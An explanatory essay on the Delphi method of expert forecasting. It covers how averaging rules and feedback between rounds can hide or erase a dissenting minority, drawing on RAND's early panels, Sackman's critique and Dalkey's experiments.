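# Anonymous Rounds of Expert Forecasting: Do They Reveal Dissent or Average It Away?

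## How the method works and what averaging does to a minority

The Delphi method gets a forecast from a group of experts who never meet. Each expert answers a questionnaire in private, sees an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. After two or three rounds, the organisers combine the final answers into one figure. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey devised the method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Technology forecasters adopted it early, medicine uses it heavily today, and in the 2020s organisers of panels on artificial intelligence (AI) have used all or part of it.

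Suppose ten experts estimate how likely an event is within ten years. Eight say 5% and two say 60%. The organisers publish one number, which is 5%, 9% or 16% depending on how they average. A reader can't tell from any of these numbers alone that a fifth of the panel thinks the event is more likely than not.

How much that matters depends on what the two know. They may have seen test results that the other eight have not, which would make them an *informed minority*, meaning panellists outside the majority who know something relevant that the majority doesn't. Or they may have misread the question. Their answers would look the same in either case. Sceptics, meaning people who doubt the majority in either direction, can also be less worried than the majority, as when eight experts say 60% and two say 5%.

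### What makes a procedure a Delphi

In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, a review of research on the method, Rowe and Wright (2001) name four necessary features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the answers. Each feature addresses a complaint about committees.

Anonymity reduces the influence of rank, because panellists cannot tell a famous professor's 5% from a junior researcher's. Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967) cites studies of small groups in which opinion followed whoever talked the most, while success in influencing the group did not correlate significantly with competence in the problem.

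Repeated rounds let people change their minds without losing face, because their colleagues cannot see who changed. Dalkey reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most of RAND's exercises, the spread of answers narrowed mainly between the first and second rounds.

Controlled feedback means that the organisers decide what panellists see between rounds. Its original purpose was to cut out "noise", meaning committee talk that serves personal or departmental interests while appearing to address the problem. Typically the organisers send back the median, which is the middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers. In the procedure that Dalkey described, they also ask anyone whose answer lies far from the median, for instance outside the quartiles, to justify it. They circulate a summary of these justifications, then collect counterarguments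 and circulate those too. So the early design included a step meant for dissenters, which many later researchers left out. Rowe and Wright report that laboratory studies in particular often ask for a single figure and no written reasons.

Members don't have to agree, because the organisers calculate the group's answer statistically, whereas a committee would have to negotiate one. Dalkey called a spread of opinions on the final round "the normal outcome". In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) added that the statistical summary has a second and probably more important purpose, which is to make sure that the final response represents every member's opinion.

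The aim has since shifted towards consensus. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), RAND's current manual, describes the method as a way to develop group consensus, which then serves as a form of evidence. In *The Delphi method*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, the facilitator repeats the rounds until the panel reaches a satisfactory level of consensus, which the chapter says means a smaller spread, not complete convergence. This shift matters to the two experts at 60%, because an organiser who is waiting for the spread to shrink needs someone to change their forecast, while one who expects a spread does not.

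The method's procedure has changed less than its purpose. Khodyakov (2023) describes ExpertLens, RAND's online version. Panellists answer a set of questions, see their own answers beside a statistical summary of the group's, discuss them on moderated, anonymous message boards, and then answer the same questions again.

One-off surveys, meetings and prediction markets each lack something that a Delphi has. In a one-off survey, people answer once and never see what the others think. This protects the two dissenters from group pressure, but nobody else learns what they know. The first round of a Delphi is nearly the same, except that panellists who expect to see each other's answers may think harder. In a meeting, people can explain and question their reasons faster than a questionnaire allows, but senior or loud members can again sway the group. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts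 that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. A confident dissenter can stake more money to move the price further, whereas a Delphi panellist with one vote in ten cannot give her answer extra weight. But traders don't have to give reasons, so an observer may not know why the price jumped.

### Three averages, one panel

The *mean* of the probabilities, also called the linear pool, is the sum of all answers divided by the number of panellists:

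mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For the panel of ten that is (8 × 5% + 2 × 60%) / 10 = 16%.

The *median* is the middle answer in a list sorted from low to high. With ten panellists, it lies halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which are both 5%, so the median is 5%.

The *geometric mean of odds* takes one more step. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 5% becomes 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and 60% becomes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The organisers multiply all the odds together, take the n-th root, and convert the result back to a probability:

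oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = G / (1 + G)

Here G is (0.053⁸ × 1.5²)^(1/10), about 0.103, and the pooled probability is 9.3%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same figure.

The table shows what the three formulas give when the minority changes and the eight stay at 5%.

| The panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
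|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 5%, two at 60% | 16% | 5% | 9.3% |
| The two move to 20% | 8% | 5% | 6.7% |
| One of the two leaves, the other stays at 60% | 11.1% | 5% | 7.1% |
| Both leave | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The two say 0.1% instead of 60% | 4.0% | 5% | 2.3% |

The median column stays at 5% throughout, and would do so whether the two dissenters said 6% or 99%. Even four dissenters at 60% would leave it there, but a fifth would raise it to 32.5% and a sixth to 60%. This protects the result from a typing error or one eccentric member, which is what an organiser wants. But Dalkey hoped the statistical summary would represent every member, and a median cannot do that if it means that each member's figure makes some difference to the result.

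When most panellists give a small probability, a minority that thinks the event more likely moves the mean much more than a minority that thinks it less likely. One panellist who goes from 5% to 60% raises the mean by 5.5 percentage points, while one who goes from 5% to almost zero lowers it by only half a point. In the last row of the table, the two dissenting experts think the event fifty times less likely than their colleagues do, and the mean falls only from 5% to 4%. If they said 0.01%, ten times lower again, the mean would still be 4.0%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 2.3% to 1.5%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero, no matter how likely the other nine panellists think the event is.

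Which average is right depends on what the disagreement means. Suppose that one of the ten experts has the correct probability and nobody knows which one. Then there is an eight in ten chance that the correct probability is 5% and a two in ten chance that it is 60%, so the overall probability is the mean, 16%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain mean, using the example of two experts who give 10% and 1% and a reader who can't tell which to trust. The mean there is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%.

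The case for the geometric mean of odds rests on how groups should learn. If all ten forecasters see new evidence and agree that it triples the odds, the geometric mean gives 24% whether they update before the organisers average or the organisers average first and update the result. The plain mean gives 27% if the forecasters update first and 36% if the organisers average first. It is at least odd for a group's forecast to depend on that order. But this argument only concerns consistency, and a consistent formula can still be repeatedly wrong about a minority that knows more.

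Dalkey showed that the median is always at least as close to the true answer as half of the panel, and that the error of the mean is never larger than the average error of the individuals. These are good reasons to prefer either average to an expert picked at random, but they don't establish how an average compares with the best-informed panellist, which is the comparison that matters for the two dissenters. If the event's real chance is above 10.5%, halfway between the median of 5% and the mean of 16%, the mean is closer to it. Below that, the median is closer. The choice of formula is therefore partly a bet on whether the minority is informed, and organisers usually make it before reading any rationales.

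### Five places where the dissent can go missing

The earliest of these places is recruitment, and the last is the final formula. If a fifth of all qualified people hold the minority view and the organisers draw ten of them at random, the panel will contain no dissenter about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With five panellists, the bottom of the range of 5 to 20 that Rowe and Wright recommend, the figure is about 33%. Random selection is the favourable case, and Dalkey remarked that small advisory groups are in practice probably never a random selection from the available experts. RAND's current manual refers to a hand-picked group. An organiser who recruits the colleagues of experts may well end up with ten people who have read the same papers. Rowe and Wright advise choosing people from different specialities, which helps. They also suggest that selecting appropriate experts should reduce the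 number of extreme values, which an organiser might misread as meaning that an extreme answer is a sign of having invited the wrong person.

The minority then revises towards the group. Between rounds, the two experts at 60% learn that the median is 5%, and they move to 20% without receiving any argument or new fact. The mean halves from 16% to 8%, while the median stays at 5% because their view never affected it. Anyone comparing the means of the two rounds would think the panel had learned something reassuring, and the narrower spread would look like growing confidence.

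Anonymous panellists can still feel pressure to move toward the majority, because the feedback shows them the group's numbers even though it hides the names. A junior panellist no longer has to contradict the professor openly, but she can still see that nearly everyone disagrees with her. Rowe and Wright list relief from majority pressure among the hoped-for benefits of anonymity, but a few pages later they concede that feedback consisting only of statistics may encourage the sort of group pressure that Delphi was supposed to prevent.

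Moving toward the median can be reasonable. Eight competent people's forecasts of 5% are some evidence even without reasons, and a dissenter who ignored them completely would be stubborn. The eight forecasts are worth much more than one if each person looked into the matter separately, but little more than one if all eight relied on the same published estimate. The median is the same in both cases, so the dissenter has to guess which one applies, and written reasons are about the only part of the procedure that could help her. The experimental evidence on who moves, and whether they should have, is mixed and needs separate treatment.

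Dropout does the same damage even if nobody changes their mind. Panellists tend to leave between rounds. If one of the two dissenters goes, the mean falls from 16% to 11%, and if both go, all three averages are 5% and the panel appears unanimous. Rowe and Wright say they do not know who leaves. Accuracy should improve if the worst panellists leave, but those who leave might just be the busiest or the most impatient. Dissenters have an extra reason to be impatient if they have twice been told they are far from the median and have had to write a defence each time.

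The organisers' summary of rationales also filters dissent, though less visibly. Ten people may write several pages between them, which someone has to condense. If the two dissenters' case rests on a technical detail that the facilitator doesn't follow, it can be reduced to "some panellists expect faster progress", and the others learn that there is disagreement but not why. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a hostile review that RAND itself published, objected that every response passes through the director before it reaches anyone else, and that respondents cannot talk to each other directly. Message boards such as those of ExpertLens partly address this objection, with a moderator in the director's place.

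The classical procedure asks only the outliers for their reasons, which lets the minority make its case but also gives it work that the majority doesn't have to do. Rowe and Wright prefer to ask everyone, because people who give similar figures may have different reasons for them. That would show the two dissenters whether the eight reached 5% for different reasons, but the dissenters' own explanations would then be only two of ten. Rowe and Wright call their recommendation tentative and ask for experiments that compare the two approaches.

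The published aggregate comes last. It can be a mean, a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme answers at each end. Rowe and Wright mention trimming as a protection against distortion. In the example, cutting one answer from each end lowers the mean from 16% to 11.9%, and cutting two from each end lowers it to 5%.

Publishing a range does not necessarily help. Organisers often print the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers. In the example, the lower five answers are all 5%, and the upper five are 5%, 5%, 5%, 60% and 60%. One common method takes the median of each half as a quartile, so the range runs from 5% to 5%. A reader who saw only the median and this range would conclude that the experts agree completely, and so would panellists who got no other feedback. Sackman asked whether it is misleading to show interquartile ranges without the full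 spread of answers, and for a panel like this one it is. A small histogram would solve the problem. Dalkey counted it as a major advantage that a group response replaces diverse answers with a single representative opinion, though in a footnote he raised the alternative of giving the decision-maker the whole distribution.

### What defenders and critics expect

Defenders of the method expect the minority to do better in a Delphi than in almost any other setting. In a meeting, the two experts might never mention 60%, especially with a superior in the room. A private questionnaire lets them give that figure safely, and the rounds let them explain their reasons to people who would have talked over them. If the reasons are good, some of the eight will move up. If the two made a mistake, they can correct it without embarrassment. Averaging also cancels part of any remaining error, because some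 experts guess too high and others too low, so the mean is closer to the truth than most of the individual estimates.

Some evidence supports Delphi's defenders. In the studies counted in Rowe and Wright's review, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five, less accurate in one and tied in two. Against plain averages of people who had not interacted, they were more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. The second tally is weaker evidence than it seems, because only five of the twelve studies reported a significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. Many of the panellists were students answering almanac questions. Both tallies also measure only the accuracy of the group's figure, so a panel would count as a success if its average improved while the one person who knew the answer gave in. But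 Rowe and Wright also write that it would be a mistake to hold more rounds in the hope of forcing agreement when panellists have fundamental grounds for their divergent forecasts.

Critics expect the feedback alone to produce agreement. Sackman argued that a panellist who has seen the median has in effect been told the "correct" answer, because she knows the organisers will report it as the best estimate. If she holds out, everyone may face another tedious round, and by the third or fourth even stubborn panellists are inclined to yield. Sackman wanted to reserve the word "consensus" for agreement that people reach by arguing and learning from each other. He compared other agreement to the results of Muzafer Sherif's experiments, in which people in a dark room watched a motionless point of light and their guesses about how far it moved converged within a few rounds.

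The critics also have a point about averaging, which cancels errors that fall on both sides of the truth. If all ten experts share a blind spot, the resulting error stays in the mean. When Dalkey compared his groups' errors with what random scatter alone would produce, he found an appreciable bias. He also noted that a group of ten has at least as much information as one person but also at least as much misinformation, and that nothing guarantees a procedure will extract the information rather than the misinformation.

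Sackman's recommendation that institutions stop using conventional Delphi altogether went further than his evidence. He conceded that he had suggested, but not proven, that the results of most applications were unreliable. His picture of weary holdouts is plausible, but he did not show how many people gave in or why. Delphi's defenders lacked this evidence too. Dalkey thought that social pressure, a second look at the problem, and information passing between panellists were all clearly at work when answers converged, but he admitted that he could not yet say how much each contributed.

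## RAND's first Delphi panels

In the early 1950s, Dalkey and Helmer asked one of the earliest Delphi panels how many 20-kiloton, Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a stated amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel's seven members were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. RAND's report on the exercise stayed secret for ten years.

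The first anonymous estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds, they ranged from 167 to 360, so the highest estimate fell from 100 times the lowest to just over twice the lowest. If the second range covers all seven experts, whoever started at 50 more than tripled their estimate, and whoever started at 5,000 cut theirs by more than 90%.

Some of that movement was probably learning. An economist may know which factories matter most to munitions output but not how many bombs it takes to stop one, and the vulnerability specialist may know the reverse. Their estimates should converge once each learns what the other knows. But the organisers chose which information to pass on, and seven people who work from the same selected material will agree more than seven who don't, even if the selection is poor. Some retellings add that the organisers also corrected the experts' final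 figures, in which case part of the narrowing came from the organisers.

To separate these causes, Dalkey and Helmer would have needed a second panel that got the same question without the feedback. They would also have needed a correct answer for comparison, which no one has ever been able to supply. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), they describe the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Consensus was therefore one of the aims from the beginning, although Dalkey later called a final spread of opinion normal.

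### Six panels on the next fifty years

A decade later RAND tried the method on a much larger scale. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. It also reprints the questionnaires, so readers can follow what happened to some of the dissenters.

The organisers approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and 7 more were RAND consultants, so about half the respondents had ties to RAND. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the philosopher Carl Hempel. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people per panel replied to each.

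The science panel's first questionnaire asked for inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the suggestions into 49 items. In the second round, panellists spread their probability for each item over a series of periods, and the organisers calculated the year by which each panellist thought the item had an even chance of being achieved. The organisers then judged that the panel had reached a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49, without giving a numerical threshold for "reasonable". They picked 17 of the remaining 39 that seemed to deserve another look and set aside the other 22.

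A Delphi study can lose dissent without anyone changing their mind. Gordon and Helmer admit that they abandoned a number of questions because these seemed relatively unimportant and the first answers diverged widely. On the questions that four of the panels answered more than once, the range of the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. That figure excludes the abandoned questions, and Gordon and Helmer say they can't guess whether the panels would have converged on them. Some of the other questions were repeated because the first answers were so scattered, and a fresh set of answers from a dozen or so people would often be less scattered by chance alone.

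### Reasons from the outliers

In the third questionnaire, the organisers gave a range of years for many of the unresolved items. They asked anyone whose date for a 50 percent chance fell outside that range to explain why. In the fourth, they presented the majority's view beside a summary of the minority's reasons, and everyone estimated again. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) uses the quartiles as the limits beyond which panellists are asked to explain their estimates, as in the procedure Dalkey described.

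The rule can bring out arguments that a median would hide. One item was the chemical control of hereditary defects by modifying genes, which the majority expected by 2000. A minority thought it would take longer or never happen, because doctors would have to intervene in the embryo and would first have to learn to grow one outside the womb. The whole panel could read this specific, checkable claim, but the median stayed at 2000. The majority turned out to be right, as French doctors reported the first clear success of gene therapy that year, in children with an inherited immune deficiency whom they had treated after birth.

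But the rule doesn't require people in the middle to explain their answers. Gordon and Helmer openly state that the panel rejects a far-out opinion only if its proponent fails to justify it. A majority opinion never has to pass that test, so the procedure won't reveal whether the majority holds it for a poor reason or because everyone has read the same article. When the organisers draw the line at the quartiles, roughly half the panel will be outside it by definition, even if the experts almost agree. Panellists can avoid writing an explanation by moving their estimates a few years towards the median.

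On another item, the view that needed defending in the last round had been held by at least half the panel two rounds earlier. The science panel estimated when the use of drugs to change personality would be widespread and socially accepted. The median was 2050 at first, so at least half the panellists who gave a date expected it in 2050 or later. In the next questionnaire the median fell to 2000. The final questionnaire then presented "by 2000" as the majority view and "50 years or more" as a minority opinion, held on the grounds that research had barely begun and that social resistance would cause delays. After that the median fell to 1983.

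The organisers had reworded the item between rounds and the panel's membership had changed, so the shift doesn't show that panellists were persuaded or gave in to the group. In the science panel, 47% of participants answered only one of the four questionnaires. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that their sharper wording had narrowed the range, and were even less certain why the median had moved. They don't report whether the people who left held different views from those who stayed.

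They anticipated the complaint that using medians was unfair to the "far-out predictor", who might turn out to be right. They thought this complaint was partly justified against their own study but invalid against the method in general. They conceded that they should have pressed harder for the minority's reasons and let panellists criticise those reasons, even if that had required another round.

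### A machine with an IQ above 150

The automation panel predicted dates for 25 developments. These are some of the developments in computing and automation, with the science panel's answer where both panels considered the same one.

| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft and predicts their paths | 1974 | 1970–1977 | Computerised radar tracking spread in the 1970s, but not to every aircraft |
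| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Hard to score: computers took over many routine business decisions, but not national planning |
| A machine understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not by 2000; AI systems brought it within reach in the 2020s |
| A direct link between brain and computer extends human intelligence (automation panel) | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Experimental implants let paralysed people control computers, which is a more modest achievement |
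| The same item (science panel) | 2020 | 1990–never | As above |
| International agreements guarantee the world's population an economic minimum, thanks to automation | 2024 | 2018–2100 | No such agreements exist |

The IQ item replaced an earlier question about when computing machines would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth. The upper quartile for that question was "never", so about a quarter of the respondents expected that it would not happen. The organisers replaced the question because they found its wording ambiguous. In the third questionnaire, the median answer to the IQ item was 1995 and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2025. The organisers then added a note that "comprehends" should be understood behaviouristically, as the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. In the fourth questionnaire, the median was 1990 and the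 middle half ran from 1984 to 2000.

Gordon and Helmer present this as an example of what clearer wording can achieve, and the final version is easier to judge. But a panellist could believe that machines would never be the main intelligence on earth and still expect one to pass an IQ test by 1990. The organisers stopped asking about the first proposition, so nobody had to answer that panellist's doubts about it.

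The last two rounds make a fairer comparison, and they raise doubts about the method. No machine could do what the item describes in 1990 or 2000. The 2020s are the earliest plausible decade for one that could, though the exact date depends on which tests count and whether the system had been trained on the questions. The quarter of the panel that gave the latest dates in the third questionnaire, 2025 or later, was therefore about right. By the fourth, the upper quartile had moved to 2000, and the panel had converged away from the answer. The added note made the task look easier, which justifies some of the shift towards earlier dates. Turnover may also explain some of it, since only 15% of the automation panel's participants answered all four questionnaires.

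The panel was also unusually sure of its IQ forecast. Across the study, the middle half of the answers spanned, on average, about as many years as there were between the time of the study and the median date. For an event expected in 1990, 26 years ahead, that would be a range of about 26 years, but on the IQ item it was 16. On the brain link, by contrast, the answers never came together, and the range from 1985 to 2600 at least shows that the experts didn't know.

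Gordon and Helmer reported dissent on unemployment by counting how many panelists held each view. Almost everyone on the automation panel thought that job losses from automation would be a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, while the majority thought that countermeasures such as retraining would prevent severe disruption. A reader learns more about the panel from that one-third figure than from any of its medians. One respondent rejected the premise, writing that technological change was no faster than it had been over the past hundred years and had no relation to the level of employment. That comment appears only in the appendix, among a selection of remarks.

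### Medians that misdescribe the panel

The war panel estimated the probability of a major war twice, in June 1963 and January 1964. The median for the next ten years was 10% both times, so it did not show that the middle half of the answers had moved clearly downwards. Gordon and Helmer found that, among the people who answered both questionnaires, none had raised their ten-year figure and the median reduction was a fifth.

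They then asked each panellist how much the risk would fall if the measures he favoured were vigorously pursued. The group's median estimate of the ten-year risk fell by 75%, but when Gordon and Helmer calculated each person's own reduction, the median was only 25%. For the 25-year risk, the two figures were 70% and 33%.

Three people are enough to produce such a gap. Suppose they start at 2%, 10% and 12% and end at 2%, 2.5% and 9%. The median falls from 10% to 2.5%, a reduction of 75%, but the individual reductions are 0%, 75% and 25%, with a median of 25%. The same person gives the middle answer both times, and that person is the most optimistic about prevention. Gordon and Helmer printed both sets of figures. In their sketch of the world in 1984, however, they put the chance of avoiding a third world war at 80 to 85% and add that the right policies could raise it to 95%. That would cut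 the risk by two-thirds or more, about twice the reduction the typical panellist expected.

### Sackman's critique and the case for the defence

A year after his report for RAND, Sackman turned his objections into a book, *Delphi Critique* (1975). He draws on about 150 studies and judges the method by the standards that the American Psychological Association and two other professional bodies had set for educational and psychological tests. He asks how investigators wrote and piloted their questions, what population their experts were supposed to represent, and whether anyone had compared the answers with facts. He argues that the opinions of experts and laypeople are indistinguishable in most cases. If that were true, it would also weaken the worry that averaging discards what an informed minority knows, because there would be little expert knowledge to lose.

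Several of his criticisms apply to the 1964 study. Its respondents were not a sample of any defined population, and half had ties to RAND. Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. One panellist complained that people who agreed on every aspect of the technology could still end up at opposite ends of a range because they had read the question differently. A minority formed this way differs from the majority in how it read the question rather than in how much it knows.

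Gordon and Helmer did not claim that their forecasts were reliable. They acknowledged that feedback exerts a mild "anonymous social pressure", and they listed comparing social pressure with persuasive reasoning as a subject for further research. But they wrote the chapters "The World of 1984" and "The World of 2000" in the plain future tense. In the second, they wrote that by 2000 people would have landed on Mars, automated communication would have given rise to a universal language, and the world's population would be about 5.1 billion. The actual population was about 6.1 billion. The population panel's middle range had stayed below a simple extrapolation of past growth throughout, and the organisers wondered whether its forecasts would have survived another round or two of examining reasons. Neither chapter mentions this.

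Gordon and Helmer had made the main defence of Delphi eleven years before Sackman's book. They argued that planners have to rely on somebody's intuition about the distant future, and that the usual objections to Delphi apply even more strongly to less systematic ways of collecting it. Sackman leaves this argument largely unanswered, since he says he does not systematically compare Delphi with rival forecasting techniques. Even if Delphi falls short of the standards for psychological tests, it does not follow that a committee would do better.

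Other defenders disputed the standard itself. Sackman reports the argument that Delphi isn't a conventional test and should be exempt from the rules for tests. He also describes how advocates such as Murray Turoff had come to present it as a general tool for communication and problem-solving among people in different places. He replies that a Delphi is usually a repeated paper-and-pencil questionnaire, whatever its advocates call it, but he was willing to keep it as an informal exercise for exploring a problem. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, proposes a different standard, that a forecast is useful if it helps planners separate genuine from avoidable uncertainty.

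The defenders are right that a forecast for 2000 could not be checked in 1975, and that an exchange of reasons can still be worth having. But the 1964 study only partly succeeds as such an exchange. Panellists on the contested items saw a minority's reasons, compressed into a sentence or so, but had no round in which to criticise them. Readers of the main report got charts of medians and quartiles, and had to go to the appendix for most of the arguments.

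Sackman preferred to replace Delphi with a rigorous questionnaire designed with trained social scientists. It could show exactly how many experts dissented and by how much, but the economists and the vulnerability specialist would never learn what the others knew. Nobody could tell at the time from forecasts about the year 2000 whether panellists learn from each other or just give way. Testing that takes questions whose answers the organisers already know, and Dalkey was running experiments with such questions by the end of the 1960s.

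## Experiments on who changes their mind between rounds

Suppose the true answer to a question is 100. Three panellists say 60 and two say 100, so the mean is 76. The organisers show everyone the mean, and some or all panellists move halfway towards it.

| Who moves | The three now say | The two now say | Mean | Gap between the camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 100 | 76 | 40 |
| Everyone | 68 | 88 | 76 | 20 |
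| Only the three | 68 | 100 | 80.8 | 32 |
| Only the two | 60 | 88 | 71.2 | 28 |

If everyone moves, the gap halves but the mean stays at 76. The mean improves only if the three who are wrong move further than the two who are right. An organiser who doesn't know the answer can't tell from the agreement which of these happened, and could easily guess wrong, because the groups end up closer together when the two who are right move away from the answer than when the three who are wrong move towards it.

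The same rule holds for any panel whose members move towards the mean. Write xᵢ for a panellist's first answer, M for the mean of all the first answers, and mᵢ for the share of the distance to M that the panellist covers. The new answer is xᵢ + mᵢ(M − xᵢ), and averaging over the panel gives

new mean − M = −Cov(m, x)

If people with higher answers tend to move further, the covariance is positive and the mean falls. So when the truth lies above the mean, the mean gets closer to it only if people with high answers tend to move less. The people who move less usually know more, but a panellist who insisted on 130 for no good reason would also pull this panel's mean towards 100.

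Revising can make the typical member more accurate without improving the group's mean. When all five members move, the three who were wrong cut their error from 40 to 32, while the two who were exactly right are now off by 12, so nobody on the panel gives the right answer any more. The average squared error of the five falls from 960 to 672, but the mean is no better.

The two lose more influence if the organisers send back the median, as Delphi organisers often do. The median here is 60, which is already the three's estimate, so only the two can move towards it. If they move halfway, to 80, the mean drops to 68.

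### Dalkey's almanac questions

In 1968 Dalkey tested how feedback affects accuracy. He paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures they were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in Africa. A typical experiment had 20 questions, and between rounds the students saw the group's median and quartiles.

Eleven groups answered a total of 220 questions. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and didn't change on 80. No group had more questions get worse than get better. Dalkey called this the basic outcome of the experiments, but noted that accuracy improved much less than the spread narrowed.

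His explanation was close to the one in the third row of the table. For each question, he separated the "holdouts", who kept their first answer, from the "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts tended to be more accurate in the first round. If the swingers move towards the group's mean, the mean moves towards the holdouts and usually gets closer to the truth.

Convergence accounted for only part of the gain. If people only converge, holdouts who start more accurate than the whole group must stay more accurate than it. Yet the number of cases in which the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts rose from 94 in the first round to 125 in the second. The median also can't change unless somebody crosses it, so some students must have done more than move towards it. Dalkey thought the feedback had led students to use knowledge they hadn't used in the first round, though he couldn't explain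 how.

He compared the students' revisions to the effect of two forces, one pulling answers towards the median and a much weaker one pulling them towards the true answer. The further a student's answer was from the median, the more likely she was to change it and the more she changed it. Students also moved to the nearest quartile more often than a general drift towards the median would explain, which suggests that some of them thought it was a safe place to stop.

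Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. In the first round, the average error had risen in proportion to the spread of answers, so a wide spread was a useful warning. After the feedback, a given spread went with a larger error. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, later had eight groups of about 20 people make short-range predictions, and found that spread and accuracy were more strongly related on these than on almanac questions. Feedback that narrows the spread may therefore remove even more useful information in forecasting. To limit convergence, Dalkey proposed telling each person only where they ranked in the group, which would give them a reason to reconsider without showing them a number to move toward.

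Feedback also made answers worse, on average, on questions where the group started out close to the truth. Dalkey suggested skipping the second round on those questions if anyone could identify them.

The feedback may not have caused the improvement. In two smaller experiments, Dalkey asked students to answer again without any feedback. After a day, one group improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. After half an hour, another improved on four and got worse on seven. A comparison group that did get feedback improved on eight and got worse on five. These differences favor feedback, but they are small for groups answering 20 questions each, and Rowe and Wright cite two studies from the 1980s in which feedback did no better than a plain second attempt, or did worse.

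A larger problem with applying these results to expert dissent is that Dalkey's students were not experts on the topics they were asked about, such as African telephones. Their answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, and someone who has guessed wildly does well to move towards the median, whatever their reason for moving. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens to an expert who disagrees with the group.

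### Why the holdouts hold out

Dalkey's holdouts, who kept their first answers, tended to cluster around the median, where people have little reason to move. The median is also closer to the truth than most individual answers, so the holdouts could have been more accurate than the swingers, who changed their answers, even if nobody could judge how good their own answer was. An informed dissenter starts far from the median, and students in that position were the most likely to change their answers.

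An accurate panellist might keep her answer because she knows the subject, feels confident or is in the majority. *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) is about these three influences. They need to be separated because knowledge is the only one that an informed minority is certain to have.

There is some evidence that panellists who know more change their minds less. In a 1996 experiment with forecasts of political and economic events, Rowe and Wright found that the panellists who were more accurate in the first round changed their forecasts less afterwards, and the group's average moved towards theirs. They also describe a 1971 study in which Jolson and Rossow put almanac questions to staff of a computing company and to naval personnel. The panels became more accurate over the rounds when the questions came from their own field, and less accurate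 when they didn't. This fits the idea that feedback helps only when somebody in the group has a good reason to keep their original answer.

Confidence is a less reliable guide to who will change their mind. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer reported in 1975 that confident panellists changed less, but Rowe and Wright found no such relation in 1996. Even where confident people do hold out, the group gains only if they are more likely to be right. When Dalkey picked out the students who rated themselves most highly, they were never more accurate than their whole group. The correlation between confidence and accuracy varied from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups. In a 1974 study by Best, self-rated experts did better than the rest, so self-ratings can be useful, but an organiser can't count on them.

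A panellist's confidence may also influence the others. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue from social psychology that panellists may treat confidence as a sign of status when it isn't a valid sign of expertise. If so, printing confidence ratings beside the answers partly undoes the anonymity of a Delphi, because panellists can still see who sounds like an expert.

People also stick to their opinions for reasons unrelated to evidence, and the effect on the mean is the same whatever the reason. In a Delphi study on farm and forestry policy, panellists who represented interest groups stuck to their opinions more than other experts did.

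Panellists have many reasons for holding out, so it is unsurprising that Delphi's record against simple averaging is good but uneven. Rowe and Wright counted twelve studies in Delphi's favour and two against, but in two of the twelve it helped only under some conditions. One of these was Jolson and Rossow's. In the other, panels became more accurate about when an event would happen but not about whether it would happen. In one of the two studies that went against Delphi, by Gustafson and colleagues in 1973, the final answers were less accurate than the first-round averages on seven of eight items. In Sniezek (1990), one of the ties, all the panellists received the same information, so they had nothing new to share with each other.

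The tally against ordinary meetings, five studies to one, may also overstate Delphi's advantage because laboratory studies usually compare it with meetings of strangers who have no stake in the result. Rowe and Wright acknowledge that members of a real committee care about the outcome and may know whose opinion to trust on which subjects, though they regard this as conjecture. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), also found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured group methods.

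### Numbers or reasons

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists three kinds of feedback organisers can give panellists: individual estimates, a summary statistic or a set of arguments. Suppose three panellists say 60 and two say 100. If the two explain their estimates, the other three have a reason to move that the median alone would not give them.

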